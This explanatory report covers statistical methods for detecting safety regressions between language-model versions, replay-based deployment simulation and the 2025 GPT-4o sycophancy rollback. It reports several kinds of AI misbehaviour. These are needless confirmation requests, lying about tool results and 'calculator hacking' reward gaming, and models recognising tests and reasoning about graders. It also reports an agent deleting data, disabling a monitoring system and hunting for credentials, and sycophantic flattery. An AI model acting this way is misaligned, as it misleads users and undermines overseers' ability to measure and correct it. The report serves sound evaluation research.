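A provider can still build a long-run record if it plans for one. It can keep old versions and rerun them whenever the test changes, as OpenAI did with three earlier versions of GPT-5.5 Instant in August. If that costs too much, it can run one version on both the old and new tests and use the difference to link the two sets of scores. The link is rough, because a harder test may not lower every version's score equally. Storing the answers also helps, because a new grader can mark them after the old model is gone. People outside the company can't do any of this with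 a model that is no longer available.

### How small a change the test can detect

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts. The old version answers 800 of them acceptably and the new version 780. Because both versions answered the same prompts, the evaluator can sort the answers into four groups:

| | New version acceptable | New version faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version acceptable** | 740 | 60 |
| **Old version faulty** | 40 | 160 |

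On 900 prompts the versions got the same label, and those prompts don't help to decide which version is better. The evidence is in the 100 that changed. If the update made no real difference, each change was as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. In 100 tosses the expected number of heads is 50, with a standard deviation of 5. Here 60 changes went the wrong way, which is two standard deviations above 50. In symbols, with b answers that became faulty and c that became acceptable,

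z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (60 − 40) / √100 = 2.0

An evaluator who treated the 80% and 78% as results from two separate samples would get a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1000 + 0.78 × 0.22/1000), or 1.8 points, and a z of only 1.1. A z above 1.96 conventionally counts as significant, so the decline is significant in the paired analysis but not in the unpaired one. Most of the noise in the unpaired analysis comes from differences in difficulty between prompts, and pairing removes that noise. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, calls an unpaired test on this kind of data invalid as well as less powerful.

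In its May card, OpenAI used a paired test called the exact McNemar test. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, describes the method, which counts only the answers that differ and calculates exactly how likely coin tosses would be to produce a split at least as uneven, instead of approximating that probability with z. In the example, the approximation gives 4.6% and the exact calculation gives 5.7%. The usual cut-off is 5%, so under the exact test the two versions would be "comparable", even though one gave 20 more faulty answers per 1,000 prompts.

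The smallest detectable change depends on the number of prompts, n, and the share of answers that differ between versions, d. The standard error is about √(d/n), and an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 2.8 standard errors. If a tenth of the answers differ, as here, the detectable change is 2.8 points with 1,000 prompts and 5.6 points with 250. Detecting a change of one point would take nearly 8,000 prompts.

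Some of OpenAI's categories may be very small. Every extremism score in its August card is a multiple of 1/53 after rounding (0.943 is 50/53, 0.925 is 49/53 and 0.906 is 48/53). This suggests a set of 53 prompts, though a multiple of 53 would also fit. If the set has 53 prompts, Sol's decline on extremism amounts to two prompts. With so few prompts, the exact test can't give a significant result unless the answers that get worse outnumber those that get better by at least six, a net fall of 11 points. A verdict of "comparable" on extremism would then have been almost guaranteed unless the regression was large.

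These calculations assume that each prompt provides independent evidence. Five rewordings of one question, or five runs of it, provide less evidence than five different questions. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) tests each task at five levels of information. It notes that the McNemar test wrongly treats the five results as independent, so it also counts how many whole tasks got better or worse.

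### Showing that a new version is no worse

"No significant difference" means the test found too little evidence of a change. A careless evaluation can easily produce that result, because the fewer prompts it uses, the less likely it is to detect a change. Suppose four answers get worse and two get better in a category of 53 prompts. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 5, so the data are compatible with a serious regression.

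Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they want to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as the standard one, and evaluators can use the same solution for language models. Before the test, the evaluator sets a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest acceptable decline. The new version passes only if the confidence interval excludes every larger decline. With too few prompts, the interval will be wide and the version will fail, which gives the provider a reason to run a larger test.

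In the example with 1,000 prompts, the estimated decline is 2.0 points with a standard error of 1.0. The largest decline still compatible with the data, at the usual one-sided 5% level, is 2.0 + 1.645 × 1.0, or about 3.6 points. The new version therefore fails with a margin of 3 points, even though the exact test found no significant difference, and passes with a margin of 5 points, even though it is probably a little worse. A provider that picks the margin after seeing the results can make almost any version pass by choosing a large enough one.

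No single margin, meaning the largest decline a provider will accept, suits every test, partly because a one-point decline on a hard test doesn't correspond to a fixed change in ordinary use. A provider might accept a three-point decline on gore but hardly any on sexual content involving minors. Smaller margins require more prompts. If the two versions are equally good and a tenth of their answers differ, a provider needs about 700 prompts for an 80% chance of passing with a three-point margin, and about 6,200 with a one-point margin. For the most serious categories, a provider may need other evidence, such as people reading every answer that changed.

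Losses within the margin can add up over several updates, as can small gains in capability, so an evaluator should compare each new version with a fixed earlier version as well as with the one just before it.

OpenAI's August card gives no margin for the forbidden-content tests and no intervals. The GPT-6 Astra card, published a month later, gives 95% intervals for the fixed set of jailbreak prompts, so readers can apply their own margin.

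### Testing many categories at once

The August card compares two new models with the old one in eight categories, which makes 16 tests. If neither new model differed from the old one, and each test independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 56%. A single significant result in a long table is therefore weak evidence of a real change.

Researchers usually respond by requiring stronger evidence from each test. With 16 tests, Holm's method requires the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing had changed) to be below 0.05/16, the next below 0.05/15, and so on until one fails. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) adjusts 40 tests this way. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the results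 that count as significant. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applies it to 408 comparisons. In its May card, OpenAI marked significant changes with an asterisk and mentioned no correction.

In a safety test, it may be better not to correct for multiple comparisons. The correction reduces false alarms, but it also lets more real regressions go unnoticed. A false alarm means the provider has to check again, whereas an unnoticed regression reaches users. It is sensible to follow up every uncorrected warning by testing that category again on new prompts. If the decline was a fluke, it will probably disappear.

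No correction for multiple comparisons is needed when a new version has to pass a non-inferiority test in every category, because a version that is unacceptably bad in even one category has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test. But good versions fail too often. With eight categories and a 90% chance of passing each, a version with nothing wrong would pass all eight only 43% of the time. Larger tests would raise that rate without relaxing the criteria for passing.

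Evaluators need to read the answers as well as the scores, because a low score can come from faulty grading. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a score of 0.868 on hate, which was low enough to investigate. It traced the score to requested translations of hateful text, which its policies allow but which had been wrongly marked as failures.

### Checking the test itself

Before using a set of prompts to compare two versions of a model, an evaluator can run it twice on the same version. Any difference found in this null test is noise, which can be considerable. When *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* tested the unchanged model Opus 5 twice on 18 flawed items, the model rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but only 11 of the 18 verdicts were the same. An evaluator who didn't know the model was unchanged could have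 mistaken the seven changed verdicts for effects of an update.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, compares a behavioural test to a laboratory scale, which should give the same reading twice for the same object and the right reading for a known weight. Kaplan built an evaluation around such checks. Its main set of prompts measures self-interest, meaning whether a model turns down chances to gain more resources or access than its task requires. The set has 30 questions, each worded six ways, and the analysis treats the 30 questions, not the 180 wordings, as independent. A second set of the same size covers accepting human oversight, and a third, with 35 questions, each with a single wording, covers refusing harmful requests.

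In the null test, 40 model configurations answered every self-interest prompt twice. The two scores typically differed by about three points in either direction, and the signed differences averaged 0.6 points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for two of the 40 configurations, which is the expected number.

Kaplan trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan compared each model with a version trained only on correct answers, so that the result would reflect the harmful content and not the extra training. The smallest drop in self-interest the test could detect was about three points when Qwen could reason before answering. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, because their answers varied more. The grader accounted for only 2% to 16% of the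 variability, so adding questions would improve the test far more than using a better grader.

An evaluator who publishes a single safety score for an update could miss a large change, as Kaplan found in an early trial. Training on entirely harmful advice lowered the average across seven kinds of behaviour by 2.6 points, well within the noise. But good behaviour dropped by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on accepting oversight, although the second drop was only borderline. The later experiments used new questions and found a drop of 12 points on self-interest, with an interval of 8 to 17.

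The more surprising result concerned reasoning. Kaplan tested the same trained versions of Qwen with reasoning on and off:

| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in points, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in points, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen passed the test if it could reason first. With reasoning off, the same weights gave a good answer 30 percentage points less often. On new medical questions, the model gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without. A few hundred reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) hid most of the change. Kaplan offers several explanations, including that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers without it, but the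 experiments don't establish which is right.

Even after training on correct advice, the models refused fewer harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell by 19 points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons, so they need repeating, but they suggest that providers should test refusals after any retraining, however harmless the new examples look.

Kaplan also argues that the grader doesn't have to be more capable than the model it marks, because its mistakes should cancel out if it makes the same ones on both versions. This works when the mistakes are unrelated to what the update changed. GPT-5.5's score on hate may be an exception. If the new model was more willing to translate, a grader that wrongly failed translations would have marked it down more often than it did the old model.

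It is unclear how far the findings apply to a service like ChatGPT. Both models are small, with eight or nine billion parameters, and Kaplan caused the drift deliberately with training data far worse than any provider would knowingly use. The study didn't test a commercial update, and it used only one training run for most amounts of harmful data. Readings of the same model on different servers differed by up to three points, which is also the smallest change the test could detect. Kaplan also chose the formal bounds for "no change" after taking the measurements, so results within them are weaker evidence that a model stayed the same.

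Still, testing at more than one thinking setting takes little extra work, and the results give a good reason to do it. OpenAI's choice to run its safety tests at the lowest setting looks sound, since this kind of drift would be easiest to find there. A provider that tested only with long reasoning could miss the drift, and users would encounter it once someone shortened the thinking time, as OpenAI did by mistake with GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026.

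## Predicting behaviour in real use by replaying past conversations

Hard prompts overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use, so a provider needs another way to estimate a fault's prevalence, the share of all real responses that show it. The provider might reasonably release an update that adds one bad answer in ten million conversations but hold back one that adds one in a thousand.

### Why test scores don't convert into real rates

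A provider could try to estimate real failure rates from test scores by checking how the two moved together for earlier models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) gives both figures for several versions of GPT-5, and the two often moved differently. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on the hard prompts about hate fell almost eightfold, from 15.9% to 2.1%, but the rate in ChatGPT only halved, from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000 replies. On sexual content, test failures fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in ChatGPT rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

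Selection probably explains much of the mismatch, since a new model can improve on the conversations that earlier models handled badly while getting worse on others.

Test sets are also narrow, because people write tests for faults they already know about. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 introduced a fault that OpenAI wasn't yet tracking and later named "calculator hacking". The model used its web browsing tool to do sums but behaved as if it had run a search. This is a kind of reward hacking, in which a model is rewarded in training for something other than what its developers wanted.

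The third difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. OpenAI found that during one stage of training o3, an earlier reasoning model, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. That stage included no alignment tests, so the model wasn't simply recognising familiar ones.

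### The five steps of deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid all these problems by using real conversations as the test. Their method, deployment simulation, replays past conversations with a model that nobody outside the company has used yet:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message, delete the rest and remove information that identifies the user.
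2. Have the candidate, the version awaiting release, write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of fault.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each fault, old or new, and count how many replies show it. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

To forecast harassment by GPT-5.4, for example, the researchers had it reply to conversations from people's use of GPT-5.2. A grader marked 36.5 replies per 100,000 as faulty. After the release, the same grader marked 63.4 per 100,000 in real conversations, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.7.

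Checking a forecast against the rate observed after release is unusual in safety testing. A score on a set of hard prompts doesn't predict a rate in real use, so it can't be checked this way. If a provider publishes both its forecasts and the later rates, outsiders can judge how far to trust its next forecast.

Replay also takes less manual work than a traditional test. Evaluators can use the same random sample to check for every fault, and they can cover more situations by replaying more conversations instead of writing new prompts.

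### How the researchers tested the forecasts

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 faults. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot emotionally. Most of the other nine were dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background. GPT-5 Thinking, the grader, labelled only the last reply in each conversation.

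The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, when they already had those models' real rates. GPT-5.4 was a stricter test because they registered their forecasts on a public site on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic, registered new forecasts on April 20, and looked at the production data for the first time the next day. They made the April forecasts without knowing the outcome, but OpenAI didn't have those forecasts when it decided to release the model.

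To test whether their forecast improved on simpler methods, the researchers compared it with two alternatives. One assumed that each fault would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The other converted scores on hard prompts into estimated rates in real use, based on how the two were related in three earlier models. The second method was available for nine kinds of harmful content.

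### Where replay did well

These are eight of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, in faulty replies per 100,000:

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
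| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. Lying about tools became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and replaying past conversations predicted this increase almost exactly. A provider that saw such a forecast before release could delay or retrain the model.

Developers deciding whether to release an update first need to know whether a fault will become more or less common. The nine kinds of content and three releases give 27 comparisons, and in 13 of them the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of those 13, and the hard prompts did so in 7.

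Replay has a clear lead, but it is based on only 13 cases. The two methods disagreed in five of them, and replay was right in all five (p of about 0.06 on the exact McNemar test). Three of the five concern extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the hard prompts about extremism, so those prompts gave no forecast, which the researchers counted as a miss. Without the extremism cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, both methods were little better than guessing. Replay got the direction right in 8 of 14 cases and the hard prompts in 9.

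The researchers also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of fault and release. (A logarithmic scale treats a rise from 1 to 10 the same as a rise from 10 to 100.) A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some faults are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For the 20 GPT-5.4 faults, the published rates give a correlation with the real rates of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for reusing the GPT-5.2 rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both methods.

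### Where replay failed

The main hypothesis was that replay would beat the previous model's rates, and the results didn't support it. The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true. If K of N replies show a fault and the forecast rate is p, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. Replay had the better score for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, nowhere near significance.

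Common faults dominate this average. Replay did much better in the category of lying about tools, worse by about as much in fabricated facts, and also much worse in calculator hacking. Without fabricated facts, the average would have favoured replay. Because the result depends heavily on a few categories, it is weak evidence that replay is useless and no evidence that it is better.

The comparison changed as the researchers revised the forecasts and fixed mistakes:

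| Version of the analysis | p-value against previous rates | p-value against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

One correction changed the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts from the registered 74 per 100,000 to 267.7. Another fixed an error that had made the hard prompts look like worse predictors than they were. Williams and colleagues warn that the final 0.047 isn't confirmatory, because they made these changes after seeing the outcomes. In the first row, which is the most relevant to a company about to release a model, replay wasn't significantly better than either alternative.

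Replay did better on the 11 faults whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with a smaller error than the previous rates for 8 of them. Large changes matter most for safety, but selecting them puts the previous rates at a disadvantage, because using those rates as a forecast assumes no change. A provider also can't know before release which rates will change, so it has to rely on the forecast. For eight of the GPT-5.4 faults, the forecast differed from the GPT-5.2 rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction for five. For the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), replay suggested a large fall, but the fault became more common.

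The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, predicting 1.7 per 100,000 when the real rate was 35.2, a factor of 21. The forecast implied that the fault would almost disappear, but it tripled. The largest error from reusing the old rates was about fivefold. Emotional reliance was one of the faults that OpenAI had retrained GPT-5 Instant to reduce in October 2025. Replay forecast that it would fall slightly from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it became 2.5 times as common.

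Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can find faults nobody was looking for. The researchers' automated search found it in a replay with GPT-5.1, and would have found it before release if OpenAI had run the search then. But this is one success, and the researchers already knew about the fault, which was fairly common. The search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new type of misaligned behaviour. Calculator hacking also shows that a replay can reveal a problem but give a very inaccurate estimate of how common it will be in the next model.

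### The replay environment and changes in usage

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in the live product, for example if a search tool returns different pages. It can also be wrong because people use the new model differently from the old one. The researchers separated the two causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations people had with it after its release. Those conversations already reflect how people use the new model, so any remaining gap between the replayed rate and the real one comes from differences in conditions.

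Suppose a fault occurs in 20 of every 100,000 replies in real use. Replaying the new model's own conversations gives a rate of 10, and the original forecast from the old model's conversations was 15. The replay environment halved the rate and the older conversations raised it by half, so the forecast was 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the true rate. Because the two errors partly cancelled, the forecast made the method seem more accurate than it is.

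For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main problem was that the replays used a different system for generating replies than ChatGPT did, and they have since fixed this. They also found that rates changed over a single model's lifetime, so it may be better to replay the newest conversations available.

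A provider already knows the current model's real rate of a behaviour, so it can estimate the environment error before release by replaying that model on its own conversations. It can then compare the candidate's replay with the current model's replay, which cancels errors common to both. For harassment, the replayed rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2, the current model, and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, the candidate. Comparing these two rates predicts almost no change. The real rate rose from 56 to 63, so this prediction was much closer than the fall from 56 to 36.5 predicted by comparing GPT-5.4's replay with GPT-5.2's real rate.

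Scaling each forecast by the error found for the old model doesn't reliably improve it. Across all nine kinds of content, scaling brings four GPT-5.4 forecasts closer to the real rate and moves three further away, so the errors evidently don't carry over consistently from one model to the next. The harassment forecast is one that improves, rising from 36.5 to 54 (36.5 × 56.0/37.6) against a real rate of 63.

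In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI adopted the method of comparing the new model's replayed conversations with the old model's. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much forbidden content as GPT-5.5, with two statistically significant changes. Sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and poor responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level and did not correct for the number of categories.

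The median environment error had fallen to 1.2-fold, which is encouraging, but that figure covers only harmful content. The 21-fold error was on a fault involving tools, and the card has no corresponding figure for such faults.

The card also shows how easily a provider can lose the ability to check its forecasts. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated that 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break the harassment rules, and described the method as experimental. By July, OpenAI had changed the replay system so much that it couldn't fairly compare the April forecasts with real rates. It forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no significant change from GPT-5.5. Most of the drop from 56 to 8.6 must therefore come from a change in the measurement or the conversations rather than a safer model. To keep a record of its accuracy, a provider would have to run the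 old system alongside the new one at least once.

### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

The researchers measured evaluation awareness with GPT-5.2 in real conversations, replays and standard tests. They gave the complete exchange to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from a test. They used other copies to search the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", or any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the answer.

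| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

Replays looked much more like real use than the standard tests did. The 5.4% for real conversations comes largely from people trying out the model informally or asking for help with school assignments, which resemble tests.

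The contrast in the first row is partly due to the format of the standard tests, which included competition mathematics problems and coding exercises that asked for a file with a set name. These are easy to recognise as tests, but recognising them doesn't necessarily change a model's answers, since it has little reason to solve an equation differently in an exam. The figures matter more for tests of honesty or obedience, where a model could behave better when it recognises a test.

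They also don't show that replay has this advantage over the hard prompts in OpenAI's system cards. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that many of the company's traditional tests also use real conversations and don't have the problem. Replay's advantage over those tests is that it samples conversations at random.

Two of the three measures depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. In one of OpenAI's test scenarios, metagaming in o3's reasoning fell from 54.9% of samples late in its capability training to 2.7% in the released model. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about the graders or had only stopped writing such thoughts down.

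Conversations in which a model uses tools are harder to replay realistically. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and by the time of the replay those files have changed. OpenAI also can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, since the test could then cause the damage it is meant to predict. The researchers instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. This simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from the date of that conversation, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge that saw a real and a simulated version side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, compared with 50% for random guessing.

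Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra tried to find passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

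The awareness results were less favourable than in the chat study. In 9.6% of the replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI points out that the 0.76% figure is a poor baseline because several different models produced the original work, and that metagaming was about equally common in real and replayed work. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model expressed suspicion, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra was behaving well only for the test, though the check can't detect suspicion that a model doesn't write down. The imitation was also a little easier to spot than in the chat study, with the judge picking the simulated version as real in 42.6% of pairs.

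### How rare a fault can be and still show up

Finding no cases in a sample doesn't mean the fault never occurs. If a fault has probability p in each reply, the chance of seeing none in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

p ≈ 3/n

With no cases in 100,000 replies, the true rate could still be 3 in 100,000, or 0.003%. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give the same figure the other way round, noting that a fault at this rate has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replies. (They replayed public conversations, a weaker substitute that outsiders can use.)

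The calculation assumes that the grader recognises every case. If it misses half, the limit doubles to 0.006%. False alarms also distort the count. A grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000 adds 10 per 100,000, which is more than the real rate of several faults in the study. In April 2026, fabricated facts seemed to have increased with GPT-5.5, but OpenAI thought that removing personal details from the conversations might have led the grader to flag acceptable replies.

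Estimating how often a fault occurs takes more data than detecting it. The forecast rate for extremism with GPT-5.4, 1.3 per 100,000, amounts to two or three replies in a sample of 200,000, so one more or one fewer would change the estimate considerably. An evaluator would need about 2.4 million replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a fault's rate had doubled from 1 to 2 per 100,000. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

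Finding a new fault also depends on whether the search detects it. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that their search would catch any new type of fault with at least ten cases among the 700,000 real conversations. A fault with a rate of 0.00286% would occur about 20 times in a sample that size, with a 99.5% chance of occurring at least ten times. They could therefore rule out new faults more common than that, provided the assumption held and there were no more than ten new types. The assumption is a strong one, and calculator hacking is the only new fault they had to test it on.

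A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. To make such failures easier to find, Williams and colleagues suggest that future work replay more of the conversations where they are likely and then correct for the uneven sample. Suppose 1% of conversations concern dangerous chemicals and an evaluator replays 100,000 of those without finding a failure. The failure rate within that group is then probably below 0.003%, which would add less than 0.00003% to the rate across all conversations. But as with any targeted test, the evaluator has to guess correctly which conversations are risky. OpenAI continues to use attacks by experts and other targeted tests for the gravest risks.

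### What replay leaves out

A replay contains only the requests that people made to the old model, so it will have few or no examples of people using a feature that arrives with the update. For example, OpenAI let free users in the United States link their bank accounts to ChatGPT in October 2026. Replaying their September conversations could not have shown how well a model would advise them with that data. The study's good results on usage come from four similar models, and its authors caution against applying them to a large change in what a model can do.

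The method also tests one reply at a time. The earlier replies in each conversation are the old model's, so a replay can't show how the new model behaves after an hour of conversation, when the user has adapted to it. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the usage error, which includes these effects, was never more than about 2.5-fold. A change of personality could have a larger effect, because users might gradually write different messages to a more flattering model.

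Some conversations never enter the sample. The study left out:

- users who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models
- Temporary Chats
- business customers on the Enterprise plan and developers using the API
- OpenAI's own staff and all work in Codex, its coding agent, apart from the separate experiment with tools
- conversations with file attachments

If people use Temporary Chats for private subjects, the sample will have too few of the conversations where a bad answer could do the most harm. A company that builds on the API has different users and gives the model different standing instructions, so it can't assume that the forecasts for ChatGPT apply to its product. It could replay its own logs with the new version before switching, which requires only permission to use the logs and a grader it trusts.

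Replay also measures only what the graders look for. The 20 categories left out honest factual errors, unequal treatment of different groups, and agreement with a user's false beliefs that weren't delusional, manic or paranoid. The "fabricated facts" category covered only statements that the model presented as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise. A provider could write graders for honest errors and excessive agreement and run them on the same replies. To test for unequal treatment, it would have to replay each conversation at least twice, changing only the user's name or another sign of the group they belong to, and compare the replies.

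## Trying the update on some users, releasing it and withdrawing it

A provider can run an A/B test to find out how people react to a new version, which a replay can't show. The provider gives the new version to a random share of users, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares the two groups over the same days. A news event or a school holiday affects both groups, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the update.

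OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the A/B test came last in the company's reviews at the time, after offline evaluations, safety tests and what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucinations and deception, but mainly to track its progress.

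The A/B test covered a small number of users. It recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between two answers shown side by side, and their usage patterns. A provider can't get this information from a fixed set of prompts, but it only measures whether people like the new version and how much they use it.

If the results are good, the provider releases the update more widely, often in stages. OpenAI tends to stage its releases by customer group. According to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the GPT‑5.6 models began with a limited preview in June, before general release. In October, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 to free users one day after paying users.

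Stages like these limit the damage from a bad update only if the provider has time to notice the problem, and one day is very little time. They also make it hard to compare users who have the update with those who don't, because paying and free users ask for different things. A provider that instead gives the update to randomly chosen users, say 1%, then 10%, then 50%, can compare similar groups until everyone has it.

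### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive. It combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, newer data and improvements to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

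One of the changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. During reinforcement learning, the scoring system uses a weighted combination of several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. User ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

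Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight w, the total reward is

(1 − w) × main signal + w × approval

Now suppose each of three changes shifts a tenth of the weight to approval. With any one change, the frank answer still scores higher, 0.76 to 0.63, but with all three the flattering answer scores 0.69 to the frank answer's 0.68, and training starts to favour it. Each change would have done well when tested separately. Finding the problem would have required testing the combined model on prompts where flattery and frankness lead to different answers.

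OpenAI evaluated the combined model, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet contributed tests to that process. The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed the good results against this subjective impression and chose to release the update.

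The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of this, and on Monday it started a rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

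According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Most of those who used it that weekend would have had the faulty version, without any fix, for about two days.

In a blog post that shares the title of OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the account to a good report on a service outage. Willison thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. That seems right, though the testers' warning was vague. Some were more worried about tone and style, and hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. A provider can make more use of such a warning if it asks the testers which conversations bothered them, writes similar prompts, and runs both versions of the model on them. That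 might take a day or two and would turn an impression into a result that people can debate.

### Why a test of approval missed the fault

An A/B test that measures approval can detect only faults that lower approval, and a fault that raises it appears as an improvement.

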